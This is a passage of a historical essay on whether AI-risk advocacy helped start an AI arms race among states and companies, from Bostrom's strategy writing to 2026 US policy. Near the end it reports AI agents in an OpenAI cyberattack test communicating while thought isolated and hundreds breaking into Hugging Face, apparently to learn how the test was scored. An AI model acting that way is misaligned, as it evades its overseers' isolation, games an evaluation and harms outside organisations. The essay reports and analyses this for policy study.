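Bostrom advised planning for governments to be ignorant, but he did not recommend keeping them ignorant. Still, an activist who followed his advice would have had little reason to brief generals. This motive for not briefing them is also new, because it concerns where a few people can make a difference and would apply even if talking to governments did not start an arms race.

Bostrom also saw a disadvantage in waiting. While nobody knows which country will develop superintelligence first, each has a selfish reason to agree to share the gains, and that reason weakens as one country pulls ahead. Yet he thought a formal worldwide agreement would be hard to reach until many more people took the prospect of superintelligence seriously. He proposed starting with a moral norm that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Companies and researchers could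 adopt it voluntarily, and governments could later write it into treaties. He recommended strategic research and recruiting careful donors and researchers, but did not call for a public campaign.

In 2002 Bostrom thought early superintelligence desirable. By 2014 he saw strong reasons to think that its dangers would decline over several decades, mainly because people would have longer to work on the control problem, though he still wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. The strategic argument therefore fitted his views much better than it had in 2002. He had also come to think that most of the expected harm from a race would come from the loss of precautions rather than from fighting. This would have given him a reason to write more about misalignment than about war, whether or not he was being discreet.

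Forum users kept returning to Tomasik's question. In 2017 one contributor argued that ridicule was useful. Advanced AI would seem silly as long as the public associated it with the *Terminator* films, but the arms race would come sooner once people saw it as something that would let its first owner take over the world. By this reasoning, the community should try to keep the subject out of the mainstream, though he wasn't sure he believed it. One person replied that advocates were spreading awareness of the risk, not the capability, and that better-informed politicians might just as well cooperate. Another suggested that, at the extreme, advocates could educate only AI researchers. A third doubted that anyone on the forum could affect public opinion, which was a reasonable doubt given that Hawking was already in the newspapers and Bostrom's work was in bookshops.

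### The letter against autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded in 2014, soon used weapon framing deliberately. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported the next day that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed. The endorsers included Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Computer Weekly's *Technology experts warn of dangers of artificial intelligence arms race*.

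The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) presented AI as a weapon, which the early advocates had mostly avoided doing. It repeated a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and said armies could have them within years. It predicted that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials and would be cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. It also predicted that terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually get them, and called them ideal for tasks such as assassination and the selective killing of an ethnic group.

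A demand for a ban seems safe from the arms-race objection, most obviously because a ban would require every state to give something up. Telling a government that AI wins wars gives it a motive to build it. The signatories instead presented a choice between starting a race and preventing one, and asked for an agreement that would bind rivals equally.

The letter also gave governments little new information, because their diplomats had already discussed autonomous weapons that April in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly inhumane arms. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

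The letter was about machines that find and shoot people, which do not need superhuman intelligence. It did not mention how AI might aid weapons research, which Shulman and Armstrong had thought was the larger military issue. So a campaigner could accept the whole strategic argument about superintelligence and still sign the letter.

The signatories also had precedents, since chemists and biologists had supported the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists had supported treaties against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. A week later, the Scientific American essay *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* urged governments to reach an agreement before such weapons threatened global security. The protest had some force because states would need the signatories' skills to build these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a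 ban, quoted Tegmark's comment that the people building the technology were saying they wanted nothing to do with this use of it. The signatories also wanted to protect their field, because they feared a public backlash against AI in general.

The letter's main argument has a weakness, though. Its signatories held that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Readers who trust the other powers to hold back will see this as a reason for a treaty, but a defence planner who expects a rival to push ahead regardless will see it as a reason to begin at once, since the signatories' argument then implies that the race is coming and the weapons will matter. Defence ministries tend to distrust their rivals, so they are more likely to read it the second way.

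Events after 2015 don't show that the letter made matters worse. Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, noted that within months of the letter the Pentagon was asking for $12–15 billion to spend on AI and autonomous weapons in 2017. But American officials had announced a drive for new military technology in November 2014, before the letter, so the letter can't have started it. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said the aim of the spending was to keep a military edge over China and Russia, and that he wanted competitors "to wonder what's behind the black curtain". He apparently wanted the reaction to secrecy that Bostrom had warned about.

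The letter did not stop the spending either. By March 2017 Walsh was describing an arms race among the world's militaries as already under way. He worried that the weapons would use "stupid AI" that couldn't tell fighters from civilians, much the same problem Rogers had raised on SL4 sixteen years earlier. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called on states to begin negotiating a treaty. The Future of Life Institute, one of the sponsors, described this as the first time government leaders had made that call.

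The letter is harder to defend against the infohazard argument. Zawahiri had written that al-Qaeda noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them, and thousands of experts had now said something similar about autonomous weapons in a letter that the news media reprinted widely. No attacker is known to have taken the idea from the letter. Islamic State dropped explosives from small commercial drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, but people flew them by remote control, and the letter expressly excluded such drones.

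So the campaign avoided the strategic objection largely because governments already had the idea. Someone telling them for the first time that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power would not have had that defence.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants produced 23 principles for AI. One is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Nearly everyone Conn interviewed about it agreed, and some gave much stronger warnings than those in the letter. Anca Dragan of Berkeley compared the result of such a race to very cheap nuclear weapons that anyone could get. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought an AI arms race was likely to end in an existential catastrophe.

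Dan Weld of the University of Washington hoped there would be no race, but the principle bothered him because it gave nobody anything to do. He said that a race takes two sides, and each can deny that it is racing while it makes its own weapons more accurate and asks the other to relax. Bart Selman of Cornell said that whether a race can be avoided may be a much harder question than whether it should be. Weld's objection applies to race framing generally, because people who condemn "the race" blame the situation, and no government has to accept that the criticism applies to it.

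A separate Asilomar principle, on race avoidance, addresses developers who might cut corners on safety, and Conn described it as being about companies racing to create AI. Neither principle covers the possibility that had worried Tomasik's friend, that states would race each other to superintelligence. The participants, who came from companies, universities and campaign groups, may have left it out from discretion, or they may equally have written down the two races they saw around them.

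The Future of Life Institute was unusual among organisations concerned with AI risk in campaigning against AI weapons, and one of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, later offered reasons why the others had neglected them. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger offered an explanation for why so few people had studied how a self-improving AI might arm itself against rivals, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a chapter in a book on AI safety. They wrote that authors typically assumed the first superintelligence would be overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else and could win with a few small interventions, without tanks, missiles or visible harm, and that most did not think of this as military action. They also mentioned an assumption that a superintelligence with weapons would use them carefully.

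They disagreed with both assumptions, arguing that an AI might need weapons before it became very clever and that several AIs might appear at about the same time. They estimated that if a thousand teams were due to succeed at random times within a year, the second would finish only about eight hours after the first, though they admitted that most AI teams were not trying to build general intelligence. Bostrom's historical gaps of a month to five years came from programmes run by two superpowers, so the two sets of figures describe different kinds of contest.

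Turchin and Denkenberger's diagnosis supports the rival explanation. They were critics who would have liked to read more about military AI, and their diagnosis doesn't mention secrecy or fear of governments. It matches what Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003, although as outsiders they might not have known about private caution.

### Builders came before generals

The strategic argument is about governments, but the first people whom AI-risk writing demonstrably moved to build AI were entrepreneurs.

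Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder, the investor Peter Thiel, who was also giving money to the Singularity Institute. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Institute's 2010 conference and met Thiel through these circles. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

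OpenAI's case is better documented because its founders wrote down their reasons. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he also recommended the book. That May he sent Musk an email, which later became public through a lawsuit. He wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI opened in December 2015.

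The argument in Altman's email closely resembles the strategic one, with a company in place of a foreign power. He thought the technology was very dangerous, that someone would build it regardless, and that the wrong company was in the lead. Scientists who feared a German bomb had reasoned the same way, as had the staff and cadets at West Point. The new laboratory counts as an additional team in the race model.

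In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person in every area). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the post, read it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had been blaming people like Altman for the human extinction he expected.

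Altman was teasing his critic, so his remark is not ideal evidence, and "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally. The researchers who made neural networks work did much more to bring general AI closer. The Spectator's statement about OpenAI also relies on Altman's word, so it isn't independent evidence. But the blog post and the email are from 2015, when Altman had no such point to make against his critic, and they show that fear of superintelligence was among the reasons for founding the company.

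It is unclear how much difference this made. A neural network had won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and large technology companies were hiring in the field before OpenAI existed. Legg was already interested in machine superintelligence before he met Thiel. Some people in the AI-risk community, though not Yudkowsky, regard the outcome as a success. They had expected general AI to come from a bank, or from a company with no interest in the danger, and thought it better that the leading laboratories had at least heard of the control problem.

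In Bostrom's terms, talk about misalignment had turned out to be an attention hazard. The idea of superhuman machines was already public, and the advocates revealed no method of building one. But they insisted that this technology, more than anything else an ambitious person might work on, would decide the future. They meant this as a warning, and some readers took it as a reason to work on the technology themselves.

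This is a problem for any theory that explains the early emphasis by discretion. A writer who left out armies and terrorists to avoid speeding AI up took a larger risk of doing so by telling the world that AI would be the most important invention ever made. Either the advocates didn't notice that risk, or they thought the warning was worth it, or, as in 2002, they wanted AI sooner anyway.

The laboratories may then have drawn governments' attention to AI. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, later called this China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler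 of the world". By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to Foreign Affairs.

China had other reasons for its plan, including economic ones, and Lee's phrase is an investor's summary rather than a finding about what officials thought. If he was right, the sequence resembles the atomic case, in which governments responded more to evidence that a weapon was feasible than to warnings. AI-risk writers would then have contributed to the race by inspiring companies rather than by telling governments about weapons.

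### Publishing about malevolent AI, and keeping research private

While the Future of Life Institute was campaigning against weapons, two computer scientists, Federico Pistono and Yampolskiy, argued in *Unethical Research* (2016) that researchers should openly study how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI. They compared AI safety with computer security, where researchers publish ways of breaking into systems as well as ways of protecting them, and this exchange keeps defenders up to date. AI safety researchers had published hundreds of papers about making a machine safe, but as far as Pistono and Yampolskiy knew, nobody had published anything on how to design a malevolent one. They thought people who wanted to prevent a dangerous AI, whether it arose by accident or by design, needed that information.

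This directly challenges the fourth premise of the infohazard argument, that public discussion helps attackers more than defenders. The reply is that the comparison with computer security overlooks patches. When a researcher finds a flaw in a piece of software, its maker can send every user a patch, often before the details are public, and attackers have an advantage only until users install it. In 2016 nobody had built the kind of AI Pistono and Yampolskiy had in mind, so there was nothing to patch and no company responsible for patching it.

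In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publication can help attackers or defenders more, depending on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence. AI researchers had borrowed that conclusion from computer security without checking that the same conditions held in their own field.

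Pistono and Yampolskiy could answer that the information was no use to an attacker in 2016 either, since he had no capable AI to misuse. That seems right, and it makes their proposal fairly harmless but also less useful. They were arguing about what the field should do later, when both sides would have more to work with. Their observation that the literature was one-sided is useful evidence of the emphasis on misalignment. It doesn't show the reason for that emphasis, though if others were deliberately avoiding the subject, Yampolskiy, who had been writing on AI safety for years, evidently felt free to discuss it.

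In February 2018 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and several other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. The institute's researchers were now writing publicly about misuse and asking which information it was wise to release.

In November 2018, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because publication promised a particular benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to understand the foundations of intelligent behaviour, and Soares thought some of what it learned might help other people build powerful AI sooner. He also expected researchers to think more freely if they did not have to wonder whether each new idea was safe to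 publish.

The policy covered technical results that might advance capabilities, so it was a precaution against data and idea hazards. It did not concern weapons or MIRI's public statements about the dangers of AI. Two contributors to the LessWrong strategy discussion had raised a similar worry six years earlier.

So the policy is poor evidence that the early advocates had kept quiet about AI weapons, and it may even count slightly against the idea. MIRI announced that it was withholding technical results, and Soares explained why at length without revealing any of them. An organisation that had held back on military AI in the 2000s could have said so just as vaguely by 2018, when states had already taken up the subject and there was little left to protect. Soares's announcement did not mention any such caution about military AI.

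### Studying what race talk does

From 2018 researchers began to examine race language itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, divided the dangers into three kinds:

1. The talk can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who believe they are in a contest have less patience for careful discussion of how to develop AI well, and if the contest is military, such talk encourages them to see the other side as an enemy.
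2. An actual race can lead developers to neglect safety, and can increase the risk of conflict between the competitors.
3. Somebody may win. A single company or state could then hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

The division is useful because people who worry about "the AI race" often mean only one of these risks. The early advocates wrote mainly about the second, that haste produces a misaligned system. The third is close to misuse, since the harm comes from a working AI and the people who own it. Only the first is about language. A norm of discretion could prevent the other two only if talk of a race helps to cause one.

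Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the language of a race might do harm, and suggested presenting AI in ways that encourage collaboration. They had no data on this, so their argument can't establish how often such harm occurs. But they described how it could happen, and historians can look for signs of it in a government's behaviour, such as whether officials begin to treat safety rules as a handicap after they adopt race language.

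In June 2018, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for an experiment by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned the respondents to four groups. One group read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, another read about the dangers of an arms race, including war, and a third read an appeal to common humanity. The control group read none of these messages. Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*.

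Everyone then rated two policies. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of such a race, even if it meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and many saw no contradiction between them.

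Most of the messages made little difference, and the nationalist text did not significantly increase support for military investment. Only the warning about the dangers of an arms race had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe estimated that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

This is weak evidence against the strategic argument. The warning about an AI arms race did not make participants want one, and if anything it made them less willing to support one. But the warning was about the danger of racing, so the result may not apply to writing that merely describes AI as a superb weapon. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of the nationalist text.

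Another limit of the design is that both policies mentioned an AI arms race, so even the control group heard of one before answering. The experiment compares ways of talking about a race. It cannot measure how people who have never thought of AI as a weapon react when they first meet the idea, which is what worried Tomasik's friend. It also provides little evidence about how states would react, because the respondents were ordinary Americans giving an immediate reaction to a short text. A defence official has secret intelligence, a budget to defend and colleagues who will ask what happens if China goes ahead. Public opinion may restrain or encourage such an official, but voters in 2018 were demanding little on this specialised subject.

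In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period to see how many presented its development as a competition. The number of such articles rose, but their share fell because the total number of articles about AI grew faster.

The number of articles describing a competition can rise while their share of coverage falls. If 100 of 1,000 articles describe one in a given year and 150 of 3,000 do some years later, the number has increased by half, but the share has dropped from 10% to 5%. Which measure matters depends on how race language causes harm. If it takes only one alarming article reaching a minister, the total matters. The share is a better guide if officials absorb a general impression of what AI is for, and by that measure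 the press was becoming less preoccupied with competition in the years when governments were announcing their national plans.

*Contending Frames* (2021), by the same team, compared the competition frame with three others: "Killer Robots", "Economic Gold Rush" and "World Without Work". Such counts show which stories about AI were available to the public, but they can't separate cause from effect. Journalists write about a race when governments announce programmes, so race language would rise along with military spending even if press coverage had no influence on officials. The counts also cover only English, and what Chinese officials read about AI is at least as important to the question.

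A better test would be to find out what particular officials had read, and whom they had spoken to, before they asked for money. Historians could do this for the MAUD report because governments eventually opened their files. Most government files on the AI programmes that began after 2016 are still closed.

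## Governments treat advanced AI as a strategic weapon, 2023–2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay in which he told American readers what Tomasik's friend had wanted to keep from governments. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever developed and wrote that the United States "must win".

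Over the next two and a half years, an official commission called for a new Manhattan Project, the White House started a programme that it compared with the original, and AI systems hacked into outside organisations. If presenting AI as a weapon draws states into a race and increases spending on AI capabilities, we should see the effect in what governments ordered and paid for during this period.

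### Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead

Aschenbrenner expected AI to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, which could let a country make a century of military progress in less than a decade. As an example of a decisive lead, he gave the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition's technology was twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself rapidly. He thought the leading country could then find a rival's nuclear submarines, sabotage its missiles with tiny drones and shoot down any that remained.

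Shulman and Armstrong had described much the same advantage in 2011, but they wanted an international agreement to control AI. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to negotiate would also see that they might never catch up if they fell a few months behind, and that any of them could quickly break out of an agreement. He wanted democracies to protect their laboratories from spies, get well ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else.

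He also thought a lead would leave time for safety. The leading country might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that it could trust its AI. It could do this with a lead of two years, but not two months.

The 2013 race model supports him on this point, because a leader who knows its rivals' skill chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. But under the same formula, arguing as he did could reduce safety by raising enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If enmity rises to 1 because both sides come to believe that the loser will be at the winner's mercy forever, the safety level falls to 0.4, and the leader would have to double its lead to restore it.

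Aschenbrenner also ranked the dangers differently from the early advocates. He took loss of control seriously, but wrote that, judging by history, the greatest existential risk from AGI was that it would help people invent new means of mass death. Terrorists or a state such as North Korea might then acquire them.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts had critics from the start. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also stood to gain from excitement about AGI, since he had recently founded an investment firm focused on it, according to a page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). The page also summarises his prediction that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

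People close to power read Aschenbrenner's essay, or at least shared it. In a forum thread titled *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one contributor guessed that Ivanka Trump's repost of the essay might have mattered more than the commission's report, because her father values personal loyalty so highly. The government's later actions are better evidence than this guess, and they suggest that it did not adopt the essay's view of AI. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay with events and found its forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response that Aschenbrenner had expected. A government would be unlikely to relax its export rules if it believed AI was the most powerful weapon in history.

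### The Commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot fund programmes itself, published its annual report with 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the first was that Congress should fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

The Commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

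The Commission framed the issue in terms of national power as a whole. It wrote that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power and collect the economic benefits far into the century. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Someone could hold this general theory about technology and states without having read anything about AI risk.

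The Commission's findings were less alarming than its recommendation. It judged that the United States led in AI models, in total computing power and, with its allies, in advanced chips, and it described China's results in AI as mixed. It mentioned Chinese work on advanced models and on military uses such as unmanned vehicles, but no Chinese programme to build AGI, whereas Germany did have a bomb project in 1939.

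People who worried about AI had long used the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Hibbard used it in 2003, Shulman and Armstrong in 2011 and Altman in 2015. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to protect such a programme from spies and saboteurs, people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it to a wider public. This is good evidence that the AI-risk circle helped to supply the vocabulary, but weaker evidence that it influenced policy, because most people in Washington would think first of the atomic bomb when discussing a large scientific project to outdo a rival.

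The recommendation did not produce the programme it asked for. Two years later, Congress had not created a national project to build AGI.

### Using the weapon comparison to argue for restraint

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who all had good connections in Washington, accepted that AI was comparable to a weapon of mass destruction and concluded that no state should try to monopolise it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had founded Scale AI, a data company with military customers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), they compared AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because they thought comparisons with electricity or the printing press failed to convey the danger.

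They wrote explicitly that AI might produce a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, or sensors that reveal every submarine and mobile missile launcher. A "fog of war machine" might deceive an enemy about what was happening. They also thought superintelligence would speed up the invention of all later weapons.

Their argument against a bid for dominance runs as follows:

1. A state that hurries to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which endangers every other state.
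2. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals completely, which also endangers them.
3. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.
4. They can do so fairly easily, for example with cyberattacks on the computers that train the AI or, in the extreme, by bombing the data centres.
5. A state that understands this will not make the attempt.

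Hendrycks and colleagues called this condition "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In 2014 Bostrom had imagined that a country losing a winner-takes-all race might attack in desperation. In their account, the expectation of such an attack would keep the peace. By this reasoning, an American Manhattan Project for AGI would be a mistake because China would notice it and could sabotage it.

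The fourth step is the weakest because rivals can sabotage a project only if they can find it and judge how far it has got. A government that took the argument seriously might hide its data centres or put them underground, which would give its rivals a reason to strike early, while they still could. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended openness about data centres, sites far from cities and clear warnings about how each side would escalate. These measures require much cooperation between governments that are threatening each other's laboratories.

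The strategy also covered competitiveness, calling for more domestic production of AI chips and describing the adoption of AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to military strength. A defence ministry could follow that advice and continue the arms race while ignoring the rest of the strategy.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they argue from this against racing to build it. A government about to lose the race might go to war to stop its rival, and both sides would risk losing control of their AI by cutting precautions. If the project succeeded, the few people who controlled it would have great power over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the democracy it was meant to defend.

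A simple example shows how these dangers change the decision. Suppose each of two states scores the outcome as 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. The decision then depends on the score for racing alone.

- If it is 4, because the winner can expect to dominate safely, racing is better whatever the other side does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Miller had in mind.
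- If it is 2, because of the risk of war and of losing control, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman think states really face.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the disagreement is about. Officials will put the value of winning near 4 if they think the control problem is easy, and lower if they think it is hard. Telling governments about misalignment could therefore change the game by lowering the value they put on winning.

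However, the argument works only against people who accept its first assumption. It does not apply to a government that wants better AI for ordinary economic and military reasons and does not expect any single system to determine who rules the world.

### What the Genesis Mission paid for

In the order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, signed on 24 November 2025, President Trump declared that the United States was in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needed an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The accompanying White House release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, instead cited the Apollo moon programme as the mission's inspiration.

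The order used race framing and was modeled on a weapons project, but its purpose was scientific research. It directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where AI would help run experiments. This was very different from the Commission's race to AGI. Scientific American also pointed out that the order had no defined budget and came amid large cuts to federal research grants.

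In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects, with $293 million available for research, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Universities lead 168 of them. The largest, worth $60 million over three years, is meant to make nuclear power plants faster to build and cheaper to run. Others deal with rare-earth metals, nuclear waste and particle accelerators. In October the department awarded another $159 million to 12 projects in a second phase, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). The first-year total was 297 projects, according to the department's notice of those awards (2026).

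Other agencies promised more money, and on 22 July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Most of the work that MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes is civilian, such as research into chronic disease and the electricity grid. But the Defense Department and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons.

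How much of this is new money is in dispute. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft in November 2026 capped funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. By then, companies had promised $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing time and access to their models.

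Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's GDP, roughly $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion. Even if all of the agencies' $5 billion were new money spent in one year, it would be about 4% of that amount. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that several "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way. They were referring to projects at corporations, which were not waiting for Congress to act.

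Genesis therefore modestly supports the strategic argument. Officials who compared their programme to a race and a bomb got money for AI, as DARPA had with Strategic Computing. But they got much less than they asked Congress for, and most of the projects apply AI to other sciences, which may do little to bring superintelligence closer.

### The response to the hacking of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages while OpenAI believed they were isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

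The attack showed both dangers at once. The agents had the skills of an effective weapon, but nobody had ordered them to attack Hugging Face. A government could respond by restraining the companies or by making sure it had the best such systems itself.

At the end of September 2026, executives of six leading companies signed an accord on AI at the White House. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as voluntary, with the companies in effect policing themselves. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its stated task was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to his post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, the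 military service he created in his first term.

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the group. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, and the officials responsible for consumer protection and the federal workforce. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Clayton has said that something that is both an opportunity and a threat needs attention, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. But he also told the *Wall Street Journal* that "The risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The cadets and staff at West Point told Chalmers something similar.

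When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

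On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American side hoped the United States and China would share methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to go on competing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

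Demonstrated danger led governments both to show restraint and to race, but the restraint was weaker. They agreed to precautions that put them at little disadvantage in the race. An alert channel reduces the chance that one government mistakes an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods may help both sides notice a dangerous model. Neither measure obliges anyone to slow down, and nor does a voluntary accord.

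Even so, the talks are more than the strategic argument would predict. If government attention only made governments hurry, two rivals that both saw AI as a source of national power would not have begun discussing its risks. Tomasik had hoped that something like this would happen decades in advance. The two governments began in earnest when AI systems could already hack into companies, and by then each side had a great deal to lose.

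### Causes that the sources cannot separate

The Commission made its recommendation five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a mass product. Either could have influenced the recommendation, but the dates do not show which mattered more.

Some causes were much older. The Commission traces China's technological ambitions to Mao and links them to a fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers. China started a national high-technology programme in 1986, a plan for homegrown innovation in 2006 and the industrial policy "Made in China 2025" in 2015. These policies did not depend on an essay about superintelligence, and neither did the first broad American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which came in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. A national commission that Schmidt chaired had already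 urged Congress in 2021 to spend far more on AI to keep ahead of China.

Aschenbrenner thought Washington and Beijing would come to take AI seriously mainly because of dramatic gains in capability, soaring revenue and enormous spending on data centres, rather than because of what people said about it. AlphaGo's victories may already have had that effect in China. If even the most prominent writer to describe AI as a weapon expected governments to respond mainly to working systems and money, the early advocates probably had less power to start a race than Tomasik's friend feared.

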